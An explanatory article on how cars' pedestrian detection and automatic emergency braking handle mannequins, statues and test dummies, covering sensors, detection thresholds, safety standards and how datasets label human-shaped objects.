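# Mannequins, statues and pedestrian test dummies: what counts as a pedestrian for a car's perception system

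## Human-shaped objects and how a car detects pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car without the driver when it predicts a collision. In many new cars it covers people on foot as well as other vehicles, so the car's sensors and software have to tell people from human-shaped objects. A *human-shaped object* is anything with the form of a person that is not one, such as a shop mannequin on the pavement, a bronze statue beside a kerb, a scarecrow, or the soft dummy that a rig pulls across the lane in front of an approaching car on a closed test track. Braking hard for the mannequin or the statue is needless, but a car has to brake for the dummy to pass the test.

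Carmakers admit that needless braking happens. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, a page of an owner's manual, states that the function may also operate for objects that resemble a pedestrian in shape or other characteristics. Reports from the road are mostly anecdotal. The OECD's *Tesla AI Sensor Malfunctions Cause Phantom Pedestrian and Vehicle Detections* (2021), an incident database entry, records drivers' reports of pedestrian detections in empty graveyards, which caused no harm. Unnamed experts in Gulf News' *Teslas driving through cemeteries 'pick up human bodies'* attribute such detections to cameras misreading headstones, statues and shadows.

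*Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), a fact sheet from the American motoring organisation AAA, lists the scenes its engineers staged with dummies: an adult crossing in front of a car travelling at 20 and 30 mph, a child darting out between two parked cars, an adult crossing the road into which the car is turning right, two adults alongside the road, and an adult crossing at night. The four cars tested, all 2019 models, avoided the child dummy in only 11% of runs at 20 mph, according to Business Insider.

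### From sensor to brake

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Other definitions and labelling rules differ, but under this one a mannequin is never a pedestrian. However, no sensor measures whether something is a person. Czarnecki and Salay split perception into two steps: a sensory channel turns the scene into images and radar returns, and algorithms then use those data to estimate what is there. When a pedestrian's true state is "standing still", the algorithm may estimate a different one.

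Cars detect pedestrians with up to three main kinds of sensor. A camera records outline, colour and texture. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echoes. Waymo (2021), which operates driverless taxis, says its radar can measure a pedestrian's speed and trajectory even in snow, fog and rain. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points from the surfaces they hit. Heavy rain can interfere with lidar and low sun can overexpose a camera, which is one reason to combine sensors. Tesla, however, moved to cameras alone in 2021, according to Gulf News.

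A detector, which is a learned program, then finds objects in these data. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes its output as a box that locates the object, a category such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence, which measures how likely the category is to be correct. Engineers set a confidence threshold and discard detections below it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) discarded stop sign detections with a confidence under 0.20. They warn against treating their thresholds as a universal benchmark, since a warehouse robot can manage with a lower threshold than a fast-moving car.

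A car's perception system uses coarse categories. In Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), researchers who studied video from self-driving cars remark that every "human-shaped blob" in the video stream counts as a pedestrian, whether the person is marching in a demonstration or running after a bus. They were describing living people, but the phrase applies equally to a mannequin.

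A single image does not show movement, so the software links detections from one frame to the next into a track. It uses the track to work out a speed and direction, then predicts a path from them. *Zeus* (2020), an account of a student-built self-driving car, illustrates a track with a box around the pedestrian, the lidar points on the body, and a line for the velocity.

Tracking also removes some false detections. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) notes that a reflection present in one frame may be gone in the next. Software can also reject a "pedestrian" who does not stand on the ground. Neither check helps much with a mannequin, which stands on the ground and appears in every frame. Cars usually avoid stopping needlessly for a statue because it is beside the road, outside the car's predicted path. This is less reliable on a bend, where Kia warns that its system may detect a pedestrian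 outside the lane and brake unnecessarily. There is no obvious reason the system would treat a statue on the outside of the bend differently.

For anything that does lie on the predicted path, the software computes the *time to collision*: how long until impact if nothing changes. In the simplest case this is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap closes,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{closing}}}$$

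*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows where this number is used in a complete braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but its design is public. Radar detects and tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates a time to collision for each one on a collision course. Once that time drops below four seconds, the detector uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A further check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If a pedestrian detection passes this check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

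Four seconds is less generous than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues use a stopping-distance formula with a reaction part and a braking part,

$$sd = \frac{s \times r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 \times f}$$

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and about 51 on wet. Four seconds at that speed amount to some 54 metres. On a wet road, then, a detector that settles on "pedestrian" a quarter of a second late has used up the margin.

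The final stage is AEB. The US standard in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision with a vehicle, object or road user in or near the car's path and applies the brakes without the driver. Production systems usually act in steps. Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist operation* describes a warning, then emergency braking, then the end of brake control after the car stops. The top speed at which the warning works depends on the object's class: about 124 mph for a vehicle ahead, but only about 53 mph for a pedestrian or cyclist.

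A car can detect a pedestrian and brake, yet still not stop in time. On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV, in front of a Waymo driverless taxi. According to the company's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child.

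### Missed people and false detections

A detector can make two kinds of error. A *missed person*, or false negative, is a real person it does not report. A *false detection*, or false positive, is a reported pedestrian where there is none under the definition in use. Whether detecting a human-shaped object is an error therefore depends on that definition. The first "pedestrian" on the course that *Zeus* describes was a child-sized dummy, and for the team detecting it was a success, although detecting the same dummy outside a toy shop would have been a false positive.

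Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, a collection of street images from 31 European cities, measure the two errors as functions of the confidence threshold *c*:

$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{FN(c)}{TP(c) + FN(c)} \qquad \text{false positives per image}(c) = \frac{FP(c)}{\text{number of images}}$$

*TP* is the number of people the detector finds, *FN* the number it misses, and *FP* the number of false detections. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer people but report more things that are not people. Raising it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors, so developers have to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

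SMIRK's requirements show one such decision. For objects with a time to collision under four seconds, Borg and colleagues allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but allow at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. The first rate is per pedestrian and the second is per image, so they can't be compared directly. The 7% miss rate is tolerable because the system tracks pedestrians across frames, and a miss in one frame does little harm if the next frame corrects it. A separate requirement limits how often the detector may miss the same person in more than one frame out of five.

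Human-shaped objects make the trade-off worse. When Braun and colleagues sorted their best detector's false detections, the main sources of confusion were clothes, reflections and depictions such as large posters. As they raised the confidence threshold, depictions and reflections made up a growing share of the false detections that remained. A higher threshold removes doubtful background shapes but leaves the posters, because the detector gives them high confidence scores. Their detectors date from 2018 and newer ones perform better, but a good likeness of a person still scores like a person. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images has the same limit, since a statue may well resemble the training data closely enough to pass.

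A pedestrian can die if a car fails to detect them. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 could not recognise all pedestrians, according to documents from US accident investigators cited by Schneier (2019) in *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident*.

A false detection usually does less harm than a missed one, but it can occasionally do a great deal. Hyundai warns that hard braking may injure passengers and throw loose objects about. A vehicle behind may also fail to stop in time. On 25 May 2026, the day it first carried passengers, a self-driving bus in Gothenburg braked hard from 27 km/h as an oncoming tour bus passed close by, and a tram following about 12 metres behind ran into it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt. The operator's investigation, summarised in The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous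 bus in Gothenburg*, found that the tram had probably not kept enough distance. No human-shaped object was involved, but a needless stop for a mannequin would expose the traffic behind to the same risk.

In the closest reported case with human figures, a driverless car made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-sized pictures of actors on a bus advertisement for people in the road, according to DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits *The Telegraph*. No one was injured. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc* traces the account to researchers at the University of York but doesn't give the date or the car's maker, so the account is only a plausible illustration.

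Borg and colleagues rate each hazard for severity and for controllability, meaning the driver's chance to correct it, so they don't always treat missing a person as the worse error. They rate a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. Needless braking, which they call ghost braking, is somewhat less severe, though it can be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Braun and colleagues use much the same reasoning when they say that driver assistance can get by with detecting about 90% of people, provided that there are essentially no false alarms.

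All of this depends on a driver who is watching the road, and the operator in Tempe was probably watching a video. A driverless taxi has nobody to make up for the missing 10%, so the balance between the errors has to shift.

A car can mistake a statue for a person, or a person for a statue, without any component malfunctioning. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such cases, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. According to Borg and colleagues, who summarise a draft of ISO 21448, it addresses hazards that come from the intended function itself when perception is not good enough for the conditions. A *triggering condition* is whatever in the environment sets off the unsafe behaviour. If a detector relies heavily on outline, a statue at the edge of the lane is a triggering condition that makes the car brake hard. The reverse error is to class a motionless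 person as a statue. An older system described in Volvo's *Collision warning system* relied on the contours of the body combined with a normal human pattern of movement, and someone standing still supplies only the contours. Kia lists among the limitations of its 2021 K5 a pedestrian who is hard to distinguish from a similarly shaped structure nearby.

### Two kinds of dummy

Engineers use a *pedestrian dummy* to test whether a car can avoid hitting a pedestrian. It is soft, so that a car can strike it without much damage to either, and its makers choose its shape and materials so that it looks like a person to a car's sensors. Standards call it a pedestrian target, and US documents call it a pedestrian test mannequin. The more familiar crash-test dummy sits inside a car as it hits a barrier and contains instruments that measure injury, such as the load on the neck and the compression of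 the chest.

A car can protect pedestrians through the design of its front, which is meant to reduce injury in a collision, or through automatic braking, which can avoid the collision or slow the car before it. Grover, Avery and Knight wrote in *The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB* (2015) that pedestrians made up nearly 20% of road deaths in Europe, and that the rules had until then protected them only through front design, with little evidence that this had worked. A good result in a braking test with a pedestrian dummy shows that the car's sensors and software responded in time to one particular figure on one particular path, but it does not measure injury.

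Some human-shaped objects will pass every check in the detection chain, and the people who resemble them most are those standing still. How a car should treat these objects depends on what a test with a dummy establishes about the protection of people, and the reverse is also true. A detector that rejected every human-shaped object, and never a real person, would also reject the pedestrian dummy, so a car that relied on it would fail the test.

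## Written definitions and labelling rules

The Merriam-Webster dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes mannequins and statues. People can apply this definition because they already know what a person is, but a detector receives only pixels, so somebody has to specify which pixels the word applies to.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, tries to turn the dictionary definition of "pedestrian" into something a developer could build to. "Going on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs, so the engineers replace "pedestrian" with "person". The dictionary defines "person" as "human", which doesn't help much. Each term is defined by another that is supposed to be more basic, and this never ends. The engineers concede that any definition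 outside mathematics has this weakness. It does more harm in machine learning, because engineers use machine learning exactly where there is a wide gap between the concept in the specification and the data the system receives.

The definition in the example is wrong because it leaves out wheelchair users, though better wording can fix that. It also relies on the word "human", which may be correct but gives a programmer nothing to test for.

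Written definitions of a pedestrian disagree even about real people. Czarnecki and Salay's definition excludes vehicle occupants and riders but leaves open whether a wheelchair is a vehicle. In the EuroCity Persons data, Braun and colleagues list wheelchairs with bicycles and scooters as things people ride, so a wheelchair user counts as a rider. SMIRK, a simulated braking system, covers only upright pedestrians, and its developers exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road.

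### Defining a pedestrian by body parts

An obvious next move is to describe what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, work out how far this gets. They treat the detector as a function that takes a camera image and answers yes or no:

$$\text{Pedestrian}: \text{PixelArray} \to \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

A complete specification would define the correct answer for every possible image. Probably no one can write one for a human category such as "pedestrian", since the evidence suggests that such categories need examples as well as rules. Engineers can instead write a *partial specification*, a constraint that every correct answer must satisfy but that doesn't settle every case.

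Such a constraint can be a sufficient condition, meaning that anything that meets it is a pedestrian. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. A constraint can also be a necessary condition, meaning that anything that fails it is not a pedestrian. Their example is a height of less than eight feet. They claim only that both conditions are highly likely to hold.

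The hedge is needed because a shop mannequin with all its limbs meets the sufficient condition, while a real person who has lost an arm, sits in a wheelchair or has their head hidden behind a sign does not. The height condition would exclude a monumental statue but not a life-size one.

Salay and Czarnecki then write the sufficient condition in formal logic, where *I* is the image and the small letters stand for parts of it:

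$$\begin{aligned}\text{Ped1}(I) \equiv{}& \text{Object}(I) \wedge \exists\, l, l', t, a, a', h \in I:\\ & \text{Leg}(l) \wedge \text{Leg}(l') \wedge \text{Torso}(t) \wedge \text{Arm}(a) \wedge \text{Arm}(a') \wedge \text{Head}(h)\\ & \wedge \text{Connected}(l, l', t, a, a') \wedge l \neq l' \wedge a \neq a'\end{aligned}$$

(As printed, the formula drops the standing posture and never connects the head to anything, so some of the meaning went missing on the way from words to symbols.)

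A program can't run this formula. To check whether an array of pixels satisfies it, the program needs tests for "leg", "torso" and the other parts, and nobody can specify those completely either. The definition therefore explains one term that lacks a complete specification using four others that also lack one, which is the *grounding problem*. Breaking the body into parts also doesn't settle whether human-shaped objects count, because whether a plastic leg is a leg is the same question as whether a plastic person is a person.

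Salay and Czarnecki suggest getting round the grounding problem by writing the specification in a form closer to the image. A wire-frame of the body, with parts that can shift and bend within limits, expresses the same intuition as the formula, and a program can lay it over the pixels. Deformable Part Models, an older family of detectors, worked this way. Engineers supplied a starting model and the program learned the rest from examples. Salay and Czarnecki still accept the result as a specification because a person can inspect and understand it. But a mannequin fits the wire-frame at least as well as most people do, because it is made to have a human shape.

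Other constraints on their list run into the same trouble. An *invariance* is a change to the image that should leave the answer alone:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

Here *F* is the detector and *g* is the change, such as moving the figure one pixel to the right, adding snow or dimming the light. Invariances are useful because they cover an unlimited number of images. But they only require consistency, so a detector that classifies a mannequin as a pedestrian in both sunshine and snow satisfies them. Knowing the usual range of heights doesn't help distinguish mannequins from people either, since shop mannequins come in ordinary human sizes.

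Only their constraints from context are aimed at mannequins. One constraint they suggest is that a pedestrian cannot be in a store window, because a figure there may be a mannequin. This is sensible but limited. The system must recognise store windows and relate figures to them, so the grounding problem recurs with the term "store window". The constraint also doesn't cover a mannequin that a shopkeeper has put out on the pavement.

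Salay and Czarnecki argue that a detector without a complete specification is harder to check, even if it works reasonably well. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers have fully specified each safety requirement and can verify every design step against it. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each software verification and testing method in the standard by how strongly the standard recommends it, and found that about half still apply when there is no specification (a score of 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing). Even these scores rely on the generous assumption that engineers can understand how the program works inside.

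Salay and Czarnecki prefer to avoid the word "pedestrian" in the requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, but in their view "detect obstacles within 10 meters" does, and engineers can program it conventionally with lidar, radar and signal processing. The obstacle requirement is also more demanding, because a system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. The car then does not have to classify a mannequin in the road, because it is an obstacle either way. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that if a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which is the pedestrian. A car that only has to avoid obstacles may not need the word, although this leaves open whether it could brake for every obstacle and still drive acceptably.

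Where developers do need the word "pedestrian", Salay and Czarnecki ask them to replace a complete specification with the strongest partial one they can write and a set of requirements for the data. Delseny and colleagues go further and say that the data set must itself count as part of the specification, so it should meet the standards engineers apply to any specification, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. They also warn that training data can introduce unintended behaviour. If they are right, the people who collected and labelled the images decided the working definition of a pedestrian.

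### What SMIRK's requirements leave to the data

SMIRK's safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, is a detailed example. Its top requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Under that requirement, Borg and colleagues set limits on missed pedestrians and false positives, and require the detector to identify pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. None of these requirements defines a pedestrian, so what counts as an error depends on the data.

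The data came from a driving simulator with a catalogue of ready-made objects. The team used the catalogue's eight human figures as pedestrians: men and women in three styles of dress, one boy and one male construction worker. Each figure crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scripted scenarios, at different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. The team used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder as non-pedestrians, with 20 scenarios each. The data included no mannequins, statues, scarecrows or posters. The operating conditions that Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK also exclude such objects. They allow nothing on the road except at most one pedestrian, and list the five shapes as possible intruders.

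Each figure and shape then went into only one of three sets of images. The detector learned from the development set, which contained a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual clothes, and the cylinder. About 2% of the images in this set showed no pedestrian. Most of those showed an empty road, and only 0.23% of the set showed the cylinder. So for this detector, "pedestrian" roughly means whatever resembles the three simulated figures more than it resembles a cylinder or an empty road. No image in the set contains a real person, because all eight figures are human-shaped objects that the team labelled as people.

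On its own, the detector exceeded the permitted one false positive per thousand images in both test sets. In one, it reported cones and spheres as pedestrians, cones about twice as often as spheres. In the other, the verification set that an independent team used for the final check, pyramids accounted for roughly half of the 330 false positives. SMIRK's additional check for unfamiliar images rejected all the shapes and cut the 330 false positives to 23, or 0.015% of images, well inside the limit. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios in which a shape was on a collision course. It therefore meets the requirement on false positives, but these results don't show how it would respond to mannequins.

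The check also rejected pedestrians. Without it, the detector missed the construction worker, the only man in the verification set, in 54 of some 67,600 images. With it, the detector missed him in 2,600, or nearly 4%, probably because his work clothes had the least in common with the three figures in the development set. For the woman in business clothes, the number rose only from 74 to 87. Overall, SMIRK missed only 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, against the 7% allowed, but it recognised the construction worker less reliably than the others, despite a written requirement to recognise pedestrians regardless of appearance.

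A convention about boxes enters the definition as well. Borg and colleagues compare the detector's box with the labelled one by their *intersection over union*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}$$

The overlap value is 1 when the boxes coincide, and a detection counts as correct at 0.5 or above. A box around a real pedestrian with a value of 0.4 is therefore a false positive. Most of the false positives that remained after the check for unfamiliar images were of this kind. The detector had found the child, who was far away and only a few pixels tall, but the box fitted badly. Borg and colleagues point out that braking would have been the right response. They report that newcomers to the project found it hard to see how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, and they recommend internal training on this.

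The paper openly acknowledges at least the general problem behind the missing mannequins, which is that its negative examples have hardly any variety. Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, and whatever is not a pedestrian automatically serves as a negative example. Images from real streets would contain far more variety. According to the paper, how to specify which negative examples a simulated data set should contain is an open question. For a pedestrian detector, human-shaped objects would be an obvious candidate.

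### How data sets label mannequins and statues

Data sets from real streets contain human-shaped objects, so their makers need a rule for labelling them. *CityPersons* is a widely used collection of 5,000 street images from 27 cities, mostly German. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked its annotators to search each image for "fake humans", such as statues, mannequins, people on posters, and reflections in mirrors and windows, and to mark them as *ignore regions*, which developers leave out of both training and scoring.

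*WiderPerson* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses much the same rule for 13,382 images collected through internet search engines with keywords such as "marathon" and "square dance". It too treats mannequins, statues, posters and reflections as ignore regions.

The annotator instructions for nuImages, a set of driving images from the driverless-car company Motional, instead require annotators to label mannequins as adult pedestrians. An official braking test in effect follows the same rule, since it uses a dummy in place of a pedestrian.

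A third possibility is to leave a human-shaped object unlabelled, which makes it background, like a wall or a tree. In SMIRK's data, everything except the eight figures is unlabelled.

| Data | Human-shaped objects in the rule | Label | If the detector reports a mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuImages | mannequins | adult pedestrian | correct detection |
| CityPersons | statues, mannequins, posters, reflections | ignore region | no effect on the score |
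| WiderPerson | statues, mannequins, posters, reflections | ignore region | no effect on the score |
| SMIRK | none in the data | background | false positive |

EuroCity Persons does not match any row exactly. Braun and colleagues marked many ignore regions, but posters and reflections still counted among their detector's false positives, so the scoring must have treated at least some lifelike images of people as background.

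Even with a written rule, annotators can mislabel mannequins. In CityPersons, they used a tool that showed them each person in turn, because an earlier project, Cityscapes, had already outlined the people in the same images. They had no such list for statues and mannequins, so they had to search the whole image for them. Any mannequin they overlooked became background by default. If Cityscapes had outlined a mannequin as a person, the tool would also have shown it as a person, and the annotator had to notice the mistake. A data set with one written rule can therefore contain mannequins under all three labels. For WiderPerson, three annotators reviewed every image, and the image went back for another round if more than half of them judged the labels wrong. This review catches mislabelled mannequins only if the reviewers notice them.

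The number of ignore regions in a data set does not show how many human-shaped objects it contains, because annotators also use the label for other purposes. In Caltech, an American data set, an ignore region can be a place where the annotator cannot tell whether anybody is there, or a group too dense to separate into individuals. The same label can therefore cover a statue the annotator recognised and a dark smudge that may be a person. Braun and colleagues count 13,172 ignore regions and about 35,000 people in CityPersons, and about 95,500 ignore regions and 218,500 pedestrians in their own EuroCity Persons. For KITTI, an older German data set, they estimate 22,600 ignore regions and only 9,400 pedestrians.

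### What an ignore region does

During training, the detector that Zhang, Benenson and Schiele used goes through roughly the following steps for each image:

1. It proposes many boxes that might contain a person.
2. The training program compares the boxes with the labels. Boxes that overlap a labelled person well enough become positive examples, and boxes elsewhere become negative ones.
3. The program draws a sample of both.
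4. It adjusts the detector so that positive examples score higher next time and negative ones lower.

An ignore region takes effect at the third step, where the program draws no negative examples from it. A mannequin inside the region is not a positive example either, because nobody labelled it as a person, so training neither penalises nor rewards the detector for reporting it.

Ignoring mannequins in training probably makes a detector more likely to report them as pedestrians. The detector has learned from thousands of real people to give a high score to a head above shoulders above legs, and it will score a mannequin the same way unless something in training teaches it otherwise. Ignoring mannequins removes the examples that could have done so. A detector trained under this rule will therefore probably report most mannequins as pedestrians, much as one trained under the nuImages rule would.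 Only the background rule discourages this, but it also teaches the detector to give low scores to things that look very much like people standing still.

Both teams measured how ignore regions affect accuracy. On the Caltech images, the CityPersons detector's miss rate, averaged over settings from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, fell from 12.70% to 11.37% once training avoided the ignore regions. Zhang and colleagues say that treating these regions as background gives the detector confusing examples. The gain for WiderPerson is less clear. On the easiest images it is 1.47 percentage points in the results table but 3.67 in the text, apparently because the two list the improvements in a different order. The same step also left out people less than 20 pixels tall. Avoiding confusing examples does seem to help, but the 1.33-point improvement on Caltech doesn't measure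 the benefit of ignoring mannequins, because neither experiment separates them from everything else in the ignore regions, which in Caltech hold mainly crowds and doubtful figures.

The evaluation program pairs the detector's boxes with the labelled people, and any person without a box counts as missed. It then discards any leftover boxes that match an ignore region and counts the rest as false positives. A detector that doesn't report the mannequin isn't penalised, because the program doesn't require a detection in an ignore region.

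Scoring can also exclude real people. CityPersons defines a pedestrian as someone walking, running or standing, which covers 83% of the people in the data. When its program scores pedestrian detection, it disregards riders (10%) and sitting people (5%), just as it does ignore regions. A detector's score is therefore the same whether or not it reports a man sitting on a park bench or a bronze figure on the next one. WiderPerson similarly sets aside riders, crowds and people who are only partly visible, and the last group makes up nearly 30% of its annotations. In these data sets, the rule for "fake humans" is one of several exclusions, and the others concern people whom a car must not hit.

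### The same detector under three rules

A small example shows how much the label matters. Suppose that a set of images contains 100 people and 10 mannequins. A detector finds 90 of the people and also reports all 10 mannequins as pedestrians. It makes no other errors. Two standard measures describe the result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

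Suppose a dataset contains 100 people and ten mannequins, and a detector reports 90 of the people, all ten mannequins and nothing else. If annotators labelled the mannequins as pedestrians, the detector has found 100 of 110 pedestrians, so its recall is 90.9% and its precision is 100%. If they labelled the mannequins as ignore regions, the ten mannequin reports are excluded, so recall is 90% (90/100) and precision is 100% (90/90). If they labelled the mannequins as background, recall is still 90%, but the ten reports count as false positives and precision drops to 90%.

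Now take a second detector that finds the same 90 people and correctly leaves all ten mannequins alone.

| Label for mannequins | Detector that reports them: recall | precision | Detector that rejects them: recall | precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 90.9% | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |
| ignore region | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| background | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Each detector misses ten real people, but the labelling rule determines which one scores better. Under the nuImages rule, the detector that better distinguishes people from mannequins scores nine points lower on recall, even though the dictionary makes the same distinction. Under the background rule, it has higher precision. With ignore regions the two are tied, so a developer who relied only on CityPersons or WiderPerson could not tell them apart.

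Counting mannequins as pedestrians can also raise a detector's score. If the images held 100 mannequins as well as the 100 people, and the first detector found every mannequin but missed the same ten people, its recall would be 190/200, or 95%. Mannequins are probably easier to find than people, at least in bright shop windows with nothing in front of them. Real data sets contain far fewer mannequins than this, so the effect on published scores is likely small, but it could be large for a car that drives along a shopping street.

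Differences between the rules also cause trouble when developers combine datasets, which they often do. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their own WiderPerson images and then on CityPersons, whose rule agrees with theirs. If someone added nuImages without changing the labels, the detector would be taught that mannequins are pedestrians in one third of the data and nothing in particular in the rest. Changing the labels would require finding the mannequins, which nuImages labels the same way as any other adult.

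### When annotators disagree

Annotators often can't tell what they are looking at. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten and colleagues (2024) measured how often people disagree. They asked a group of annotators "is this a human being?", with yes, no and unsure as the possible answers, and computed an ambiguity score that rises as the answers divide. Six yes, two no and two unsure, for example, give a score of 0.6. Removing training instances that scored 0.65 or more, which would just spare this example, improved their detector's precision and average miss rate. They cautioned that developers need to understand their data before pruning it this way, because the remaining images may no longer be representative.

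The 2024 work concerns a single detector, but its result is consistent with the gains from ignore regions. In both cases, the detector did better without examples that confused it.

This kind of ambiguity score measures whether annotators can tell what an object is, not whether the definition of a pedestrian covers it. A pedestrian in dark clothes 80 metres away at dusk may split the annotators evenly, although they would all agree that a person there counts as a pedestrian. When a mannequin stands ten metres away in good light, all ten annotators recognise it and answer no, so its ambiguity is as low as possible and a filter that removes ambiguous instances will keep it.

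The written rules differ most on mannequins. Ten annotators following the nuImages instructions would all label a mannequin as an adult pedestrian, and ten following CityPersons would all mark it as an ignore region. High agreement between annotators shows that a rule is clear enough to follow, but not that it labels objects correctly. For any given use, at most one of these rules can be right about mannequins.

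## What sensors and detectors can tell apart

A rule that labels mannequins and people differently helps a car only if its sensors can detect a difference between them at the distance where the car has to decide. Any feature used to identify a mannequin must also be one that real people don't share. Mannequins and people differ physically in many ways. A living person is warm, consists mostly of water and is never completely still. A shop mannequin is usually a hollow shell of plastic or fibreglass, a statue is bronze or stone, and a scarecrow is straw and old clothes on a pole.

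Researchers have measured people and test dummies in some detail, but measurements of statues, shop mannequins and scarecrows are hard to find. For these, one mostly has to infer from their materials what signals a car's sensors would receive.

### Shape, texture and pose in camera images

On camera, a mannequin has much the same outline as a person. Its texture differs, because plastic shines and bronze is about the same colour all over, but texture only shows up with a lot of pixels. In the street images used by Feifel, Franke and colleagues in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a 1.7-metre pedestrian 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall. A head is roughly an eighth of a person's height, so it is about 24 pixels tall. At 54 metres, which a car covers in four seconds at 30 mph, the whole person is about 77 pixels tall and the head about ten.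 At that size, the image may show that a head is the colour of bronze, but not that its eyes are painted on. A camera with twice the resolution shows the same detail at twice the distance, but that doesn't help if the mannequin is wearing a coat and hat and facing away from the road.

Detectors also seem to rely more on shape than on surface. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the YOLO family of detectors, tested detectors trained on photographs on two collections of artworks, one of them devoted to Picasso. YOLO's accuracy at finding people fell less than that of the other detectors. The paper's explanation is that artworks differ greatly from photographs pixel by pixel, but the people in them have similar sizes and shapes. A detector that finds the person in a painting will presumably also find one in a life-size bronze, which is closer to a real body in proportion and depth.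 This result is old and comes from flat pictures, so it makes the conclusion likely but doesn't prove it.

*Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs* (2016) sorted a detector's errors on artworks containing 1,088 labelled people. In that collection, a painted person counts as a correct detection. Slightly more of the false positives came from badly placed boxes than from mistaking background for a person. Some of the background errors were animals, which also have faces and bodies.

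A direct test would be to run current detectors on a few hundred street scenes containing statues and mannequins and count how many they report, but published results of this kind are hard to find. The closest is in *Zeus*, which describes a student-built car that detected a child-sized dummy. The team had trained the car's camera detector on an adult-sized dummy but not on this one. The detector still found it because the two looked alike, but only within 15 metres. The team had lowered the car's target speed to 3 metres per second, which left five seconds to react. At 30 mph, 15 metres would have left just over one second. One dummy is a tiny sample, but the result shows that a detector can recognise a figure as a pedestrian without having been trained on that figure.

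Studies of false positives on street images don't count statues and mannequins separately. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that the most common source of error in a leading detector of the time was background objects, mainly vertical structures. The paper suggests giving the detector more of the surroundings and a rough estimate of height. That should help it reject a tall pole but not a life-size statue.

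Feifel and colleagues use the term *ghost detection* for a false positive that has nothing to do with any pedestrian nearby, as opposed to a badly fitted box around a real one. They trained 44 detectors of four types and measured how often each missed clearly visible people in the foreground. For the best type, the average miss rate was 3.8% when they limited all false positives per image and 1.6% when they applied the same limits to ghosts alone. The rate is lower for ghosts alone because leaving out the badly fitted boxes lets developers use a lower confidence threshold. A detection of a mannequin that annotators had left as background would count as a ghost, but so would a detection of a lamp post, and the published numbers don't separate them.

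Confidence scores don't separate real pedestrians from lookalikes either. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) ran a detector over a large photo collection and found 43,860 images in which the detector was more than 80% confident of an object that matched no label, or of the wrong class. These cases cover many kinds of objects, and some may be due to missing labels, but a score above 0.8 doesn't guarantee a correct detection.

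Pose is an unreliable way to tell mannequins from people, because shop mannequins tend to stand upright with their legs together, and so do many people at a kerb. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared miss rates for pedestrians in different poses and found that every detector missed people with their legs together significantly more often (p < 0.01). The paper notes that this stance often means someone is waiting at a crossing or a light. The detectors also found people with bent elbows more reliably than people with straight arms. Training a detector to reject stiff upright figures would rule out some mannequins, but the detector would also miss more of the people it already misses most.

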